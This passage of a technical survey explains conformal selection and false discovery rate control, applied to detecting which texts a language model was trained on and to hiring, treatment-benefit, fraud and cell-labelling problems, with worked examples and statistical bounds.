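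When a pool contains no members, every non-empty list is entirely wrong, so the FDR equals the probability of getting a non-empty list. If the old and recent articles were exchangeable, this probability would be at most 10%, and ten old articles would rank ahead of all the recent ones in only about one audit in a thousand.

A difference in age removes that limit. Under exchangeability, each old article has a 0.1% chance of ranking ahead of all 999 recent ones. If age raises that chance to 1% and the articles vary independently, the auditor gets a false list at least 54% of the time. At 2%, a false list is almost certain.

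The scaling step in Liu and colleagues' method makes this worse. Old articles with low perplexity have few p-values near one, so the estimated share of non-members is too low. If the estimate is one half when the pool contains no members, BH in effect runs at 20%, and five such articles are enough for it to return a list.

The method can also make the opposite error and miss members if scanning errors or archaic spelling raise the perplexity of the old texts above that of recent ones.

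### Guessing membership without the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much members and non-members differ in eight published datasets. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the texts or captions and never query a model. If the two groups came from the same distribution, such a classifier could do no better than guessing.

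They used three simple techniques. One extracts the dates in a text and guesses "member" if they all fall before a threshold. Another learns which words are typical of members and non-members, and is trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The third looks for rare words and phrases that occur almost only in members.

The table compares the blind classifiers with the best published detectors, which do query a model. Some rows give the AUC, and the others give the share of members found when a method wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members. All figures are percentages.

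| Dataset | Measure | Best detector | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
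| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

On WikiMIA, the date rule alone found 52.3% of members, more than the best detector. For the arXiv papers in the fifth row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

The comparison is not quite even, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, while a detector such as Min-K% needs no such training. Some of what they learned was also specific to the dataset. On BookMIA, the AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when no author appeared in both the training and test sets. That is still far above chance, though, and the date rule needed no training.

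Shi and colleagues also used BookMIA to set the threshold for their search for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. BookMIA's non-members are all recent books, so an older book that GPT-3 had never trained on could have passed the threshold just because of its age.

A blind classifier has no information about the model, so it cannot tell an old page that was used in training from one that was not. Detection scores do contain information about the model, but they also vary with the age of the page. Das and colleagues describe experiments by Duan and colleagues on the Pythia models, in which detectors appeared to work better the later the non-members were written.

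Conformal selection may still work when a blind classifier succeeds, because it reduces each text to a single score, and two groups of texts can differ in vocabulary but have the same distribution of perplexity. To check that the distributions match, however, an auditor would need a set of old texts known to be non-members, and anyone who had such a set would use it for calibration instead.

### The same problem with images

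Liu and colleagues also tested their method on the two VL-MIA image datasets. In one, the members are Flickr photographs used in training and the non-members are photographs collected later. In the other, the members are training images from the web and the non-members are pictures generated by DALL-E.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on visual features of these images, without using the models under examination. Its AUC was 94.9% on the Flickr images and 72.9% on the DALL-E images. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) used more basic features, such as texture patterns, and reached 99.1% and 99.9%. The best published detectors had reached 94.2% and 84.0%.

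Blind classifiers did not always outperform detectors. On a harder version of WikiMIA, Emelyanov and colleagues' blind classifier reached an AUC of 57.7%, against 64.0% for the best detector. On LAION-MI, their classifier used image features and found 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is close to guessing, whereas Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions. An auditor who finds no differences between two groups may therefore have looked at the wrong features.

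Miyamoto and colleagues then built a fairer benchmark. They trained a vision-language model entirely on public data, so they knew exactly which images it had used, and they chose non-members from similar sources and the same period. The benchmark has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. Their blind classifier's AUC was between 51.5% and 58.3%, so the match was good but not perfect.

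Ten detectors, including versions of the score that Liu and colleagues used for images, had AUCs between 40.7% and 52.7% on this benchmark. When they wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, they found at most 7.8% of members. Miyamoto and colleagues tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and other models may retain more of their training images.

If a score cannot separate members from non-members at all, BH run at q = 0.10 with a fair calibration set returns an empty list at least 90% of the time.

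### Can a detector prove that a model was trained on a text?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that detectors of this kind cannot give convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on a given text. A judge would want to know the false positive rate, which is how often the test flags a text that the developer did not use. To define this rate, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected the text and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The rate is the probability that the test flags the text when the developer has removed it.

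Estimating this probability directly would require retraining the model many times. An outsider cannot do this even with unlimited computing power, because the training data and methods are secret. Researchers instead count how often the detector flags other texts that the existing model was not trained on.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where this substitute fails completely. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on a certain text has a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and a loss of 1 in the other half. (The loss is low when the model gives the text a high probability.) On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 wrongly identifies the first text as training data in half of all runs, but its false positive rate measured on the other texts is zero.

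They propose a test that avoids retraining. Before publication, the owner draws the text at random from N alternatives, and later ranks all N by the model's loss. If the model did not depend on the draw, the published text ranks among the lowest k with probability at most k/N. A conformal p-value uses the same reasoning, but here the owner's random draw creates the exchangeability that an auditor with recent articles has to assume.

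Liu and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to limit the error rate of a list instead of testing texts one by one. Limiting the list's error rate deals with the occasional text whose loss is low by chance. The FDR is an average over draws of texts, so a few such texts count towards the permitted errors, provided they are equally common in the calibration set.

Limiting the list's error rate does not solve the problem of age, because the proof that the limit holds assumes exchangeability, just as a test of a single text does. Age also shifts the scores of many candidates in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel in a longer list. Even a slight difference can ruin a list, as in Choi's example of misleading molecules.

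### Texts from either side of the cutoff

One remedy is to consider only candidates published just before the cutoff and calibrate on texts published just after it. Meeus and colleagues did this with arXiv papers from February and March 2023, the dataset in the sixth row of the table. The blind classifier found only 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so the two months were hard to tell apart.

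They were still not identical. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from the template of a computer-vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and the conference's submission deadline also fell in March.

The main limitation is that the comparison doesn't cover older texts. It may also miss the texts the developer used. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer with a cutoff in February 2023 may have last copied arXiv much earlier, in which case none of the February papers are in the training data. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so the training data is likely to contain fewer copies of them and the model is less likely to memorise them.

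Official cutoffs can also be wrong. Some developers update a model without changing the stated date, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material. In conformal selection, this mistake reduces the auditor's power but does not raise the error rate. Suppose ten of the 999 calibration texts were in the training data and have very low perplexity. A candidate with higher perplexity than those ten but lower than the other 989 has a p-value of 11/1,000. With 1,000 candidates and q = 0.10, BH would need at least 110 such candidates before it listed any.

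### Unpublished texts from the same source

A publisher may have unpublished articles from the same years as the disputed ones, so the two sets would not differ in age. But articles usually stay unpublished for a reason. Drafts are less polished than final versions, and the model may give the final version a higher probability even if it trained on neither.

Publication also makes a fair comparison harder, because people write about published texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still give the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing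 the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

The same applies to a news archive, because other sites quote and summarise published articles but not unpublished ones. Private texts from the right source and period are a better comparison than recent texts, but using them still biases the result towards finding members. The bias is probably small for obscure articles and large for famous ones.

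Few owners have enough private texts. With 99 private texts, a pool of 1,000 candidates and q = 0.10, any non-empty list must contain at least 100 candidates.

### Withholding documents at random

An owner can remove the difference in quality by withholding a random sample of texts before publication. Suppose a publisher has 1,499 finished articles, keeps 499 of them private, chosen at random, and publishes the rest. The published and withheld articles are then exchangeable at the moment of publication. With 499 calibration texts and 1,000 candidates, the shortest possible list at q = 0.10 has 20 articles. The drawback is that the publisher must leave a third of its articles unpublished.

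Random withholding does not undo the effects of publication, so quotations and summaries remain a problem. The developer's own selection can also bias the comparison. If the developer used none of the 1,000 articles, they are all non-members and, apart from the effects of publication, comparable with the withheld ones. If it used some, the non-members are the ones it left out, and they may not be typical.

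If the developer removed the publisher's best-known articles for legal reasons, the non-members in the pool are articles that other sites quote heavily, so their perplexity is low and their p-values are too small. If the developer removed badly written articles, the non-members have high perplexity and their p-values are too large, which makes false identifications less likely. Random withholding therefore gives a sounder test of whether the developer used any of the articles than of which ones it used.

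### Hidden random markers

Adding a random marker to each document avoids most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest a news provider could give every article a random nine-digit number, or hide a random string in the page's code. The provider later checks whether the model gives the actual marker a higher probability than other markers the provider could have drawn. Because the marker carries no information, other writers have no reason to repeat or respond to it.

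Markers also let the owner limit the error rate of a list without calibration texts. If the owner draws each article's marker independently, an unused article's marker has a uniform rank among its alternatives, whatever the article's age, quality or fame. The ranks of different unused articles are independent, so ordinary BH applies. With 9,999 alternatives per article, the smallest p-value is 1/10,000, which is small enough for BH to list a single article from a pool of 1,000 at q = 0.10. The error limit holds however the developer selected articles, as long as the selection did not depend on the markers.

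The largest drawback is that markers only protect future publications, not an archive that has been online for years. The model must also have retained the marker, which is doubtful if it appeared only once in the training data. A crawler that keeps only visible text would drop a hidden string. In the example, the auditor has to compute ten million losses, so the developer has to allow extensive access to the model. A positive result does not show where the developer got the article, because a copy on another site may include the marker.

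Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner uses a language model to write or rephrase the text so that words from one list appear slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also use those words more often. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect this pattern even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. The owner must change the wording before publication, and if a whole archive shares one key, detecting the watermark shows only that the developer used some of the archive.

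### Making the model reproduce the text

For texts that are already public, the strongest evidence that a model was trained on them is a long passage that it reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If an auditor tries P prompts, and U continuations were about equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a model not trained on the text produces the right one is at most about P/U.

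This bound is useful only if U is much larger than P. A correct continuation of "1 2 3 4" doesn't show that the model was trained on the sequence, because the continuation is obvious, whereas the opening of a news report has many plausible continuations. Researchers therefore look for outputs of at least about 50 tokens that are hard to predict, and use prompts that are short or unrelated to the passage. Nobody can count P and U exactly, but Zhang and colleagues say that studies following these rules have reported no evidence of false positives.

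Testing whether a model can reproduce a text requires no calibration set, so the age of the candidates does not matter. But the test finds only texts that the model has memorised almost perfectly, and it gives no error rate for a list of the texts it identifies. A model can also learn a famous passage from a page that quotes it, so reproducing the passage shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the rest of the book was.

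### Reweighting recent texts

Liu and colleagues suggest using weighted conformal p-values to handle differences between calibration and test data, but leave this to future work. Recent texts that resemble the old candidates would count for more than those that don't.

The obstacle is a lack of overlap between the candidates and the recent texts used for calibration. Suppose all the candidates are of a kind that makes up only 1% of 999 calibration texts. About ten of those texts then have a weight of 100 each, and the rest have a weight of zero. A candidate that beats all ten has a p-value of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. With 1,000 candidates and q = 0.10, BH would therefore select either at least 910 of them or none.

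Using cruder features, such as topic and length, would increase the overlap but bring back the original problem, because an old and a recent article that match on both can still differ in perplexity due to the events they mention. Using the exact words would capture those differences, but blind classifiers separate WikiMIA's old and recent pages so well by their words that hardly any overlap would remain.

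The weights should also be based on a comparison between the calibration texts and the non-members in the pool, but the auditor cannot tell which texts are non-members. Using the whole pool instead is correct only if the developer's choice of texts did not depend on the features used to compute the weights. Weighting could correct a moderate difference, such as more sports articles in one group, but it cannot make recent non-members a substitute for old ones.

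### Use as legal evidence

In copyright cases, the owner must give a specific list of works, which is what Liu and colleagues' method produces. Their example is Strike 3's July 2025 suit against Meta, in which a second film company, Counterlife Media, is also a plaintiff. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that the number of films has since risen from 2,396 to 2,973 and that the claim could be worth up to $446 million, which is about $150,000 per film.

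In June 2026 the case survived Meta's attempt to have it dismissed, according to McGrady's *Meta to Face AI Training Allegations in Lawsuit Brought by VMG* (2026). Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reported that the judge found the allegations sufficient to infer a "coordinated effort" by Meta to gather data. By late October 2026 the case was in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

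The evidence so far concerns who downloaded the films. Strike 3 has traced file-sharing to internet addresses that it links to Meta. Meta replies that an address does not identify the person who used it, and that most of these addresses belong to third parties. Van der Sar's *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* reports that Meta's own investigation found employees who had apparently viewed or opened the films. Meta says this was unauthorised and unrelated to AI training. These accounts of the filings mention no statistical test of Meta's models.

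It is unclear whether any court has relied on a membership statistic. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2024 that copyright owners who sue AI developers typically present passages or images that the model reproduced instead, as *The New York Times* did against OpenAI.

A list from conformal selection would face several objections in the Strike 3 case. Liu and colleagues tested texts and still images, not films. The calibration set would have to consist of later films, which may look different, or unreleased ones, which have no reviews, clips or pirated copies online. Even if the comparison were fair, a list of 500 films with 10% errors would include 50 that Meta had not used, worth up to $7.5 million in damages. The list would also cover only the training and could not show who downloaded the films.

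Courts can also order a developer to disclose its training data, which makes statistics unnecessary if the disclosure is complete. In another copyright case, Meta said it had used only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. In such a dispute, lawyers could use a list from conformal selection to decide which titles to ask about. A false entry would then waste one question, and the developer's own records would show whether it had used the work.

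## What else has it been used for?

Researchers have also tried conformal selection on job applicants, patients and bank customers, and a related method on cells in tissue samples. All the evidence comes from simulations or past data.

### Shortlisting job applicants

Companies often keep hiring data confidential, so Jin and Candès tested the method on a public dataset of 215 job applicants. The features include education, work experience and gender. An applicant counts as qualified if they received a job offer, so a wrong pick is a shortlisted applicant who didn't receive one. In each of 100 random splits, they used 86 applicants to train the model, 86 for calibration and 43 as the test pool.

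The average share of wrong picks stayed within limits of 10%, 20% and 50%. At the two looser limits, clipped p-values found nearly all the qualified applicants. (At 50% this may mean little, because shortlisting everyone would meet the limit if at least half of the applicants were qualified.) Null-reference p-values found far fewer, and their share of wrong picks varied more between runs, because they use only the unqualified applicants in an already small calibration set. If 30 of the 86 calibration applicants were unqualified, any shortlist at the 10% limit would have to include at least 14 of the 43 applicants, compared with five for clipped p-values.

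Later work has added little data. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares screening methods on the same 215 applicants. Liu and colleagues tested their online method, which never withdraws a selection, on a second public dataset of 1,500 applicants. With a 20% limit, the FDR was close to 20% at all three points they checked in the stream. This method suits hiring better than a chat service, because an applicant not selected at first can stay on a waiting list and join the shortlist later.

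A recruiter may also want a shortlist of people with varied backgrounds. *Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests diversity-aware conformal selection on hiring data and molecules. The method replaces p-values with e-values, another measure of evidence, and uses optimal stopping theory to choose e-values that maximize the list's expected diversity within the FDR limit.

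### Screening out fewer qualified people

A shortlist can meet its FDR limit and still leave out most of the qualified applicants. For employers concerned about fairness, Jin and Candès suggest flipping the sign of the outcome, so that the method selects applicants to screen out and an error means screening out a qualified one. A hospital could do the same to filter out low-risk patients while limiting the share of high-risk patients among those filtered out. The hiring experiment tests only the version that selects qualified applicants.

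Even with the reversed limit, the method can screen out every qualified applicant. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and the method screens out 400. All 20 could be among the 400, and the error rate would be exactly 5%. An employer who wants to limit the share of qualified applicants it loses can skip BH, compute null-reference p-values from qualified past applicants, and screen out only applicants with a p-value of 5% or less. On average, this loses at most 5% of the qualified applicants, provided they are exchangeable with the past ones.

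### Outcomes known only for people already hired

A job offer is a convenient outcome to predict because the employer can record it for every applicant. But it reflects a recruiter's decision, not how well the person would have done the job, so a model that repeats past recruiters' prejudices makes no errors by this measure. Job performance would be a better outcome to predict, but an employer observes it only for the people it hired.

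Jin and Candès describe the same problem in college admissions. A college may want applicants who are likely to graduate within four years, but it knows the outcome only for students it admitted. Those students differ from the new applicants even if the population of applicants never changes. As with molecules, weighted p-values can correct for this only if past choices depended solely on recorded features.

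Interviewers also rely on impressions that nobody records. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 30 of them would do the job well. The interviewers hire 20, of whom 15 do well. The success rate in the calibration data is then 75%, but only 30% of new applicants with the same record would succeed. For molecules, the remedy is to label a random sample of the pool, but for applicants that would mean hiring people at random.

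### Which patients would have benefited from a treatment?

A treatment benefits a patient who does better with it than without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. For an untreated patient, the counterfactual outcome is the one that would have occurred with treatment.

Jin and Candès use conformal selection to pick untreated patients who would have done better with a treatment. The unknown outcome is how the patient would have done with the treatment, and the cutoff is the patient's actual outcome. A wrong pick is a patient who would have done no better with the treatment. Treated patients form the calibration set because their outcomes with treatment are known. If a coin toss decided who received the treatment, the treated and untreated patients are exchangeable.

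Suppose an untreated patient has a health score of 50, and a model predicts 62 with treatment. The cutoff is the untreated score, 12 points below the prediction. If 3 of 99 treated calibration patients scored more than 12 points below their own predictions, the p-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 4%. The clipped form would not work here, because nobody knows which calibration patients benefited. With the groups swapped, the same method can look for treated patients who would have done better without the treatment, so that they can leave a trial early.

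When doctors choose whom to treat, treated and untreated patients differ, so the calibration patients need weights. If patients of a certain kind receive the treatment with probability e, their weight is proportional to (1 − e)/e. This works only if the recorded features capture everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, which is the least secure assumption outside randomised trials.

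In simulations with 250 treated patients for calibration and 100 untreated candidates, the FDR stayed within a 10% limit. Power depended on how patients' outcomes with and without treatment were related, which no one can observe in real data. Patients who did very badly without treatment tend to get small p-values. Power was lowest when these patients tended to do badly with treatment too, and highest when they tended to do well with it.

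The paper's other test uses a partly synthetic dataset based on a randomised experiment in schools, with 256 untreated students as candidates. Students in schools with moderate achievement levels showed the strongest evidence of benefit. Jin and Candès report which students the method selected but not how many selections were wrong.

### Adding data from outside a trial

Liu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data*, ask whether patients with the same recorded features benefit from a treatment on average. Selecting a patient is an error only if patients with those features don't benefit on average, so a correctly selected patient may still do worse with the treatment. In return, the framework can select patients before they are treated.

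Each trial patient gets an estimated benefit, called a pseudo-outcome. In a trial with equal chances of treatment, a treated patient's estimate is the predicted benefit plus twice the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. For an untreated patient, twice that difference is subtracted instead. Suppose the models predict 4 years of survival with treatment and 3.5 without. A treated patient who survives 4.5 years has an estimated benefit of 0.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.5 years. Single estimates are noisy, but they average out to the true benefit over many patients with the same profile. The framework uses these estimates to compute clipped p-values and then applies BH.

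Trials are often too small to show which patients benefit, so the framework also trains the model on external data, such as a patient registry. Calibration uses only trial patients, so bias in the registry can worsen the ranking without affecting the FDR guarantee. The guarantee does require the candidates to be exchangeable with the trial patients.

The proof also requires scores based on the estimated benefits to be a conservative substitute for scores based on the true ones. Liu and colleagues checked this in simulations, but their results do not support the assumption. The substitute scores tended to be larger, which they regard as the safe direction. Larger scores are safe when they widen a prediction interval, but here the p-value counts the calibration scores below the candidate's score, so larger calibration scores make the p-value smaller and selection easier.

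In simulations with trials of 50 to 200 patients, 800 external patients and 100 candidates, the false discovery rate stayed within a 15% limit, even when half of the external patients had biased outcomes. External data usually raised power, with the largest gains in the smallest trials.

The framework's retrospective case study concerns early lung cancer, where surgeons can remove a whole lobe of the lung or only part of one. Liu and colleagues used data from 694 patients in a randomised trial, and trained the model on some of them plus 3,000 from a US cancer registry. The candidates were 800 registry patients matched to the trial, with a limit of 20%. The evidence that the smaller operation gave longer survival over five years was strongest for older patients and those with smaller tumours. But the plot showing this pattern highlights adjusted p-values below 0.35, so the 20% limit does not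 apply to it.

The weakest assumption is that the registry patients are comparable with the trial patients. The models used age, sex, race, tumour size and tumour type, but not lung function, which often influences the choice of operation. If the registry patients had weaker lungs, their benefit could differ from that of trial patients with the same profile. The true benefits are unknown, so the case study cannot show the error rate.

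### Finding outliers when normal cases change

In outlier detection, the calibration set contains only normal cases, and a wrong pick is a normal case flagged as unusual. A bank looking for fraud might have balanced its calibration set by including extra transactions by women. The set then has a different mix from the bank's new transactions, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Jin and Candès use their weighted procedure to correct for this difference, which keeps the FDR at or below q times the share of normal cases in the pool.

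They tested this in simulations and on a bank's records of 41,188 marketing calls, with the 4,640 successful calls as the outliers. They drew the test pool to include more clients who were older, married, educated and housed. Over 1,000 random splits, the FDR stayed within limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. A model trained on both kinds of call found far more of the successful ones than a model trained only on unsuccessful calls. Plain BH with weighted p-values and the repaired procedure made different decisions on at most five of about 3,700 calls.

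The shift in this experiment was artificial, so the weights were known. A real bank would have to estimate them from a pool that mixes normal transactions with the fraud it is trying to find.

### Auditing cell labels at random

Pathologists label the cells on a tissue slide by type, and AI models can propose the labels. The methods for accepting machine labels for text and images need a labelled sample that represents the remaining items. On a slide, the mix and appearance of cells change from region to region, so a sample from one region may not represent another.

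*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) therefore introduces CARED, a method that keeps checking labels throughout the work. CARED uses prediction sets instead of BH and handles each batch of about 500 neighbouring cells in four steps.

1. For each cell, list every type whose score from the AI model reaches that type's threshold.
2. Draw a random sample of the batch, usually 10%, for an expert to label.
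3. Among the other cells, accept the model's label if the list has at most one type. Leave the rest for later review, with the list as a guide.
4. Use the expert's labels to adjust the thresholds for the next batch.

The adjustment works through a level for each cell type, which sets how many cells of that type the threshold may miss. With a target miss rate α and a step size γ,

new level = old level + γ × (α × number audited − number missed).

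Suppose α is 10%, γ is 0.01, and the lists for three of ten audited cells miss the true type. The level falls by 0.02, for example from 0.10 to 0.08. The lists then tend to get longer, and the method accepts fewer labels automatically.

The level cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, every list includes the type and the misses stop. If it rises above one, every list misses the type and the level falls again. The number of misses among audited cells therefore stays within a fixed distance of α times the number audited, so the miss rate approaches α as audits accumulate, even if the batches differ from one another. The unaudited cells have the same miss rate in the long run, because the audited cells are a random sample of each batch, drawn after the lists are fixed.

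CARED's guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all unaudited cells, including those left for later review, so it does not limit the FDR. Neither does the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, which CARED extends. Zhang and colleagues leave control of the error rate among accepted labels to future work.

The researchers tested CARED retrospectively on 315,404 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary slides, using labels based on gene activity in place of the expert's answers. The miss rate approached 10% for most cell types, and up to 70% of the lung cells went without expert review. For endocrine cells, which make up 2% of the pancreas cells, CARED accepted almost no labels. The final error rate stayed close to 10% with CARED, but it varied widely across 200 repetitions when the researchers instead calibrated once on ten random pancreas batches.

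A further test used 1,374 colon cells that one person had labelled over 37 rounds. The error rate was again close to 10%, but the method used only about 137 audited labels, and the theory gives no firm bound for such a short run. The guarantee also assumes that the expert's labels are correct. The interface shows the model's preferred label and asks the expert to correct it if necessary, so the audit would miss some of the model's errors if the expert accepted that label too readily.

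## What does an average error rate say about one list?

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the average false discovery proportion (FDP) across many lists. An auditor who takes a list of texts to court has only one list, and its FDP can be far above that average.

Suppose a method returns an empty list in 80% of runs and a list that is half wrong in the other 20%. The FDR is then 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. The method meets a 10% limit, yet everyone who actually receives a list from it receives one that is half wrong. In general,

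FDR = (probability of a non-empty list) × (average FDP of the non-empty lists).

This happened in Srivastava and Kassetty's lipophilicity test. At the 10% limit with calibration on new scaffolds, the average FDP was 13.9%, but 12 of the 18 lists were empty, so the other six had an average FDP of about 42%. A user can roughly estimate this risk beforehand by repeatedly splitting the labelled data into a calibration set and a mock pool and counting the empty lists.

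### One calibration set, many batches

The FDP depends on luck in the pool and luck in the calibration set, and a larger pool reduces only the former. Take null-reference p-values, with K calibration nulls and M nulls in the pool. On average, a share t of the pool's nulls have a p-value of at most t. Song and colleagues derive the variance of this share, which for any t that is a multiple of 1/(K + 1) equals

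t(1 − t) × [1/M + (1 − 1/M)/(K + 2)].

As the pool grows, 1/M shrinks to zero but 1/(K + 2) stays the same. With 99 calibration nulls and t = 5%, the share of nulls let through has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points however large the pool is. About one calibration set in ten lets through more than 8% of the nulls instead of 5%.

Suppose an answer filter judges a batch every week, each batch contains 1,000 wrong answers, and the cut-off stays at 5%. The filter should accept about 50 wrong answers a week. If the operator drew a new calibration set each week, good and bad weeks would average out to 50. If the operator uses the same set all year, every week has the same bias. With one of the unlucky sets, the filter accepts more than 80 wrong answers in an average week, and that average doesn't get closer to 50 over time.

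Increasing the calibration set to 999 nulls reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 points. Alternatively, the operator can make the p-values larger, so that with 90% confidence they are valid for the calibration set actually in use. Bates and colleagues introduced such p-values, and Song and colleagues give a tighter version. With 99 nulls, a p-value of 0.05 must rise to at least about 0.08, so the filter accepts fewer answers. A deployed answer filter needs this correction more than a compound shortlist does, because a laboratory may use its calibration set only once.

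### Three habits that void the guarantee

Users often raise q when the list is too short. Suppose a pool contains no targets, and a user raises q until the list has at least one member, then reports that q. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the reported q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. It averages 50%, even though every item on every such list is an error.

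Song and colleagues tried a milder version on the drug–protein pairs from Jin and Candès's work. Their hypothetical analyst starts with a target error rate of 5% and raises it five percentage points at a time until the list includes at least 5% of the pool. The final target tended to be lower than the list's actual share of errors.

Trying several scores and keeping the longest list can also raise the FDR. Suppose a pool has no targets, and each of ten useless scores has a 10% chance of returning a non-empty list. If the scores are independent, at least one returns a non-empty list in 65% of runs, so the FDR is 65% instead of 10%.

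Retraining the model on the calibration data can be even worse. The model can memorise which calibration examples are nulls and give them all its lowest score. Every candidate then outscores every calibration null and gets the smallest possible p-value, so BH accepts the whole pool.

Splitting the calibration data avoids all three problems. The user makes the choices on one half and calibrates on the other. This leaves fewer examples for the p-values, which matters when the calibration set is already so small that the procedure can return only a long list or an empty one. The remedies below are meant to avoid that loss.

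### A bound on the errors in the list itself

Song and colleagues replace the average error rate with a bound on the error in the user's own list. For example, the bound might state with 90% confidence that at most 20% of the list is wrong. It holds for every cut-off at once, so the user can look at all the possible lists before choosing one.

The bound uses the imaginary p-values from Jin and Candès's proof. For nulls, these are no larger than the real p-values, so the number of nulls with real p-values below any cut-off is at most the number of imaginary p-values below it. Nobody can compute the imaginary p-values, but their joint distribution depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the pool, so a computer can simulate it.

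1. Draw n + m random numbers between zero and one, and compute p-values for the last m by ranking each of them among the first n.
2. Let F(t) be the share of these p-values that are at most t. Find the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the value T that 90% of the simulations do not exceed.
4. For each cut-off t in that range, bound the number of false picks by m × (t + T√(t(1 − t))). Divide by the length of the list to bound the FDP.

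Suppose T is 0.14, which is roughly right for 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 candidates. If 200 candidates have p-values of 0.02 or less, BH accepts them at a level of 10%. The bound is 1,000 × (0.02 + 0.14 × 0.14), or about 40 errors, which is 20% of the list. A further step uses the fact that each added pick can add at most one error. If at most 10 of the first 100 candidates are wrong, at most 30 of the first 120 are.

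On the drug–protein pairs, the bound stayed above the true false discovery proportion at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. The bound also remained valid when the analyst kept raising q.

The drawback is the gap between 10% and 20% in the example. A user who wants 90% confidence that no more than a tenth of the list is wrong needs a much stricter cut-off, and finds fewer targets. Song and colleagues concede that the bound can be loose at any single cut-off, including the one BH picks, because it has to hold for all of them at once. The remedy is most important for a list offered as evidence, since nobody will average its error rate with those of other lists.

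The 90% refers to fresh draws of both the calibration set and the pool. An operator who reuses one unlucky calibration set may therefore see the bound fail for many batches in a row.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the user choose the error level after seeing the data. It replaces p-values with e-variables, which are non-negative random quantities whose average is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. A large value is evidence against it, because if the null hypothesis is true, a value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 1/20.

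Their e-variable compares a candidate's score s with the calibration scores, none of which may be negative:

e = (n + 1) × s / (s + sum of the calibration scores).

Calibration targets add almost nothing to the sum. If a candidate is exchangeable with the n calibration examples, its score makes up 1/(n + 1) of the total on average, so its e-variable averages one.

The e-BH procedure, a version of BH for e-variables, selects the k candidates with the largest values if the k-th largest value, e_k, is at least m/(αk), where α is the error level. For every possible list, Zhu and Simeone calculate the lowest α at which e-BH would accept it, which is m/(k·e_k). The table shows an invented example with 100 candidates.

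| Length of the list | Smallest e-value on the list | Declared level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 40 | 8 | 31.3% |

A laboratory with money for 30 assays can take the third row and report a level of 16.7%. This would not be safe with ordinary p-values, and the reason it is safe here takes only a few lines. As in the proof for BH, each null on a list of length k adds 1/k to the FDP. With e-BH, it is on the list only if its e-value is at least m/(αk), which means that 1/k is at most α × e/m. Adding this up over the nulls on the list gives

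FDP/α ≤ (sum of the nulls' e-values)/m.

The right-hand side does not contain α, so the bound holds however the user chose the level. The right-hand side has an average of at most one, so FDP/α does too. The same argument with p-values would need 1/p to have a finite average, but that average is infinite when p-values are uniformly distributed.

The guarantee limits the average ratio of the actual error rate to the declared level, so it limits the FDR only approximately. Suppose half of all runs have a declared level of 10% and contain no errors, while the other half have a declared level of 50% and are entirely wrong. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, which satisfies the theorem. But the declared level averages 30%, while the FDR is 50%. Zhu and Simeone's approximation works best when the declared level varies little between runs.

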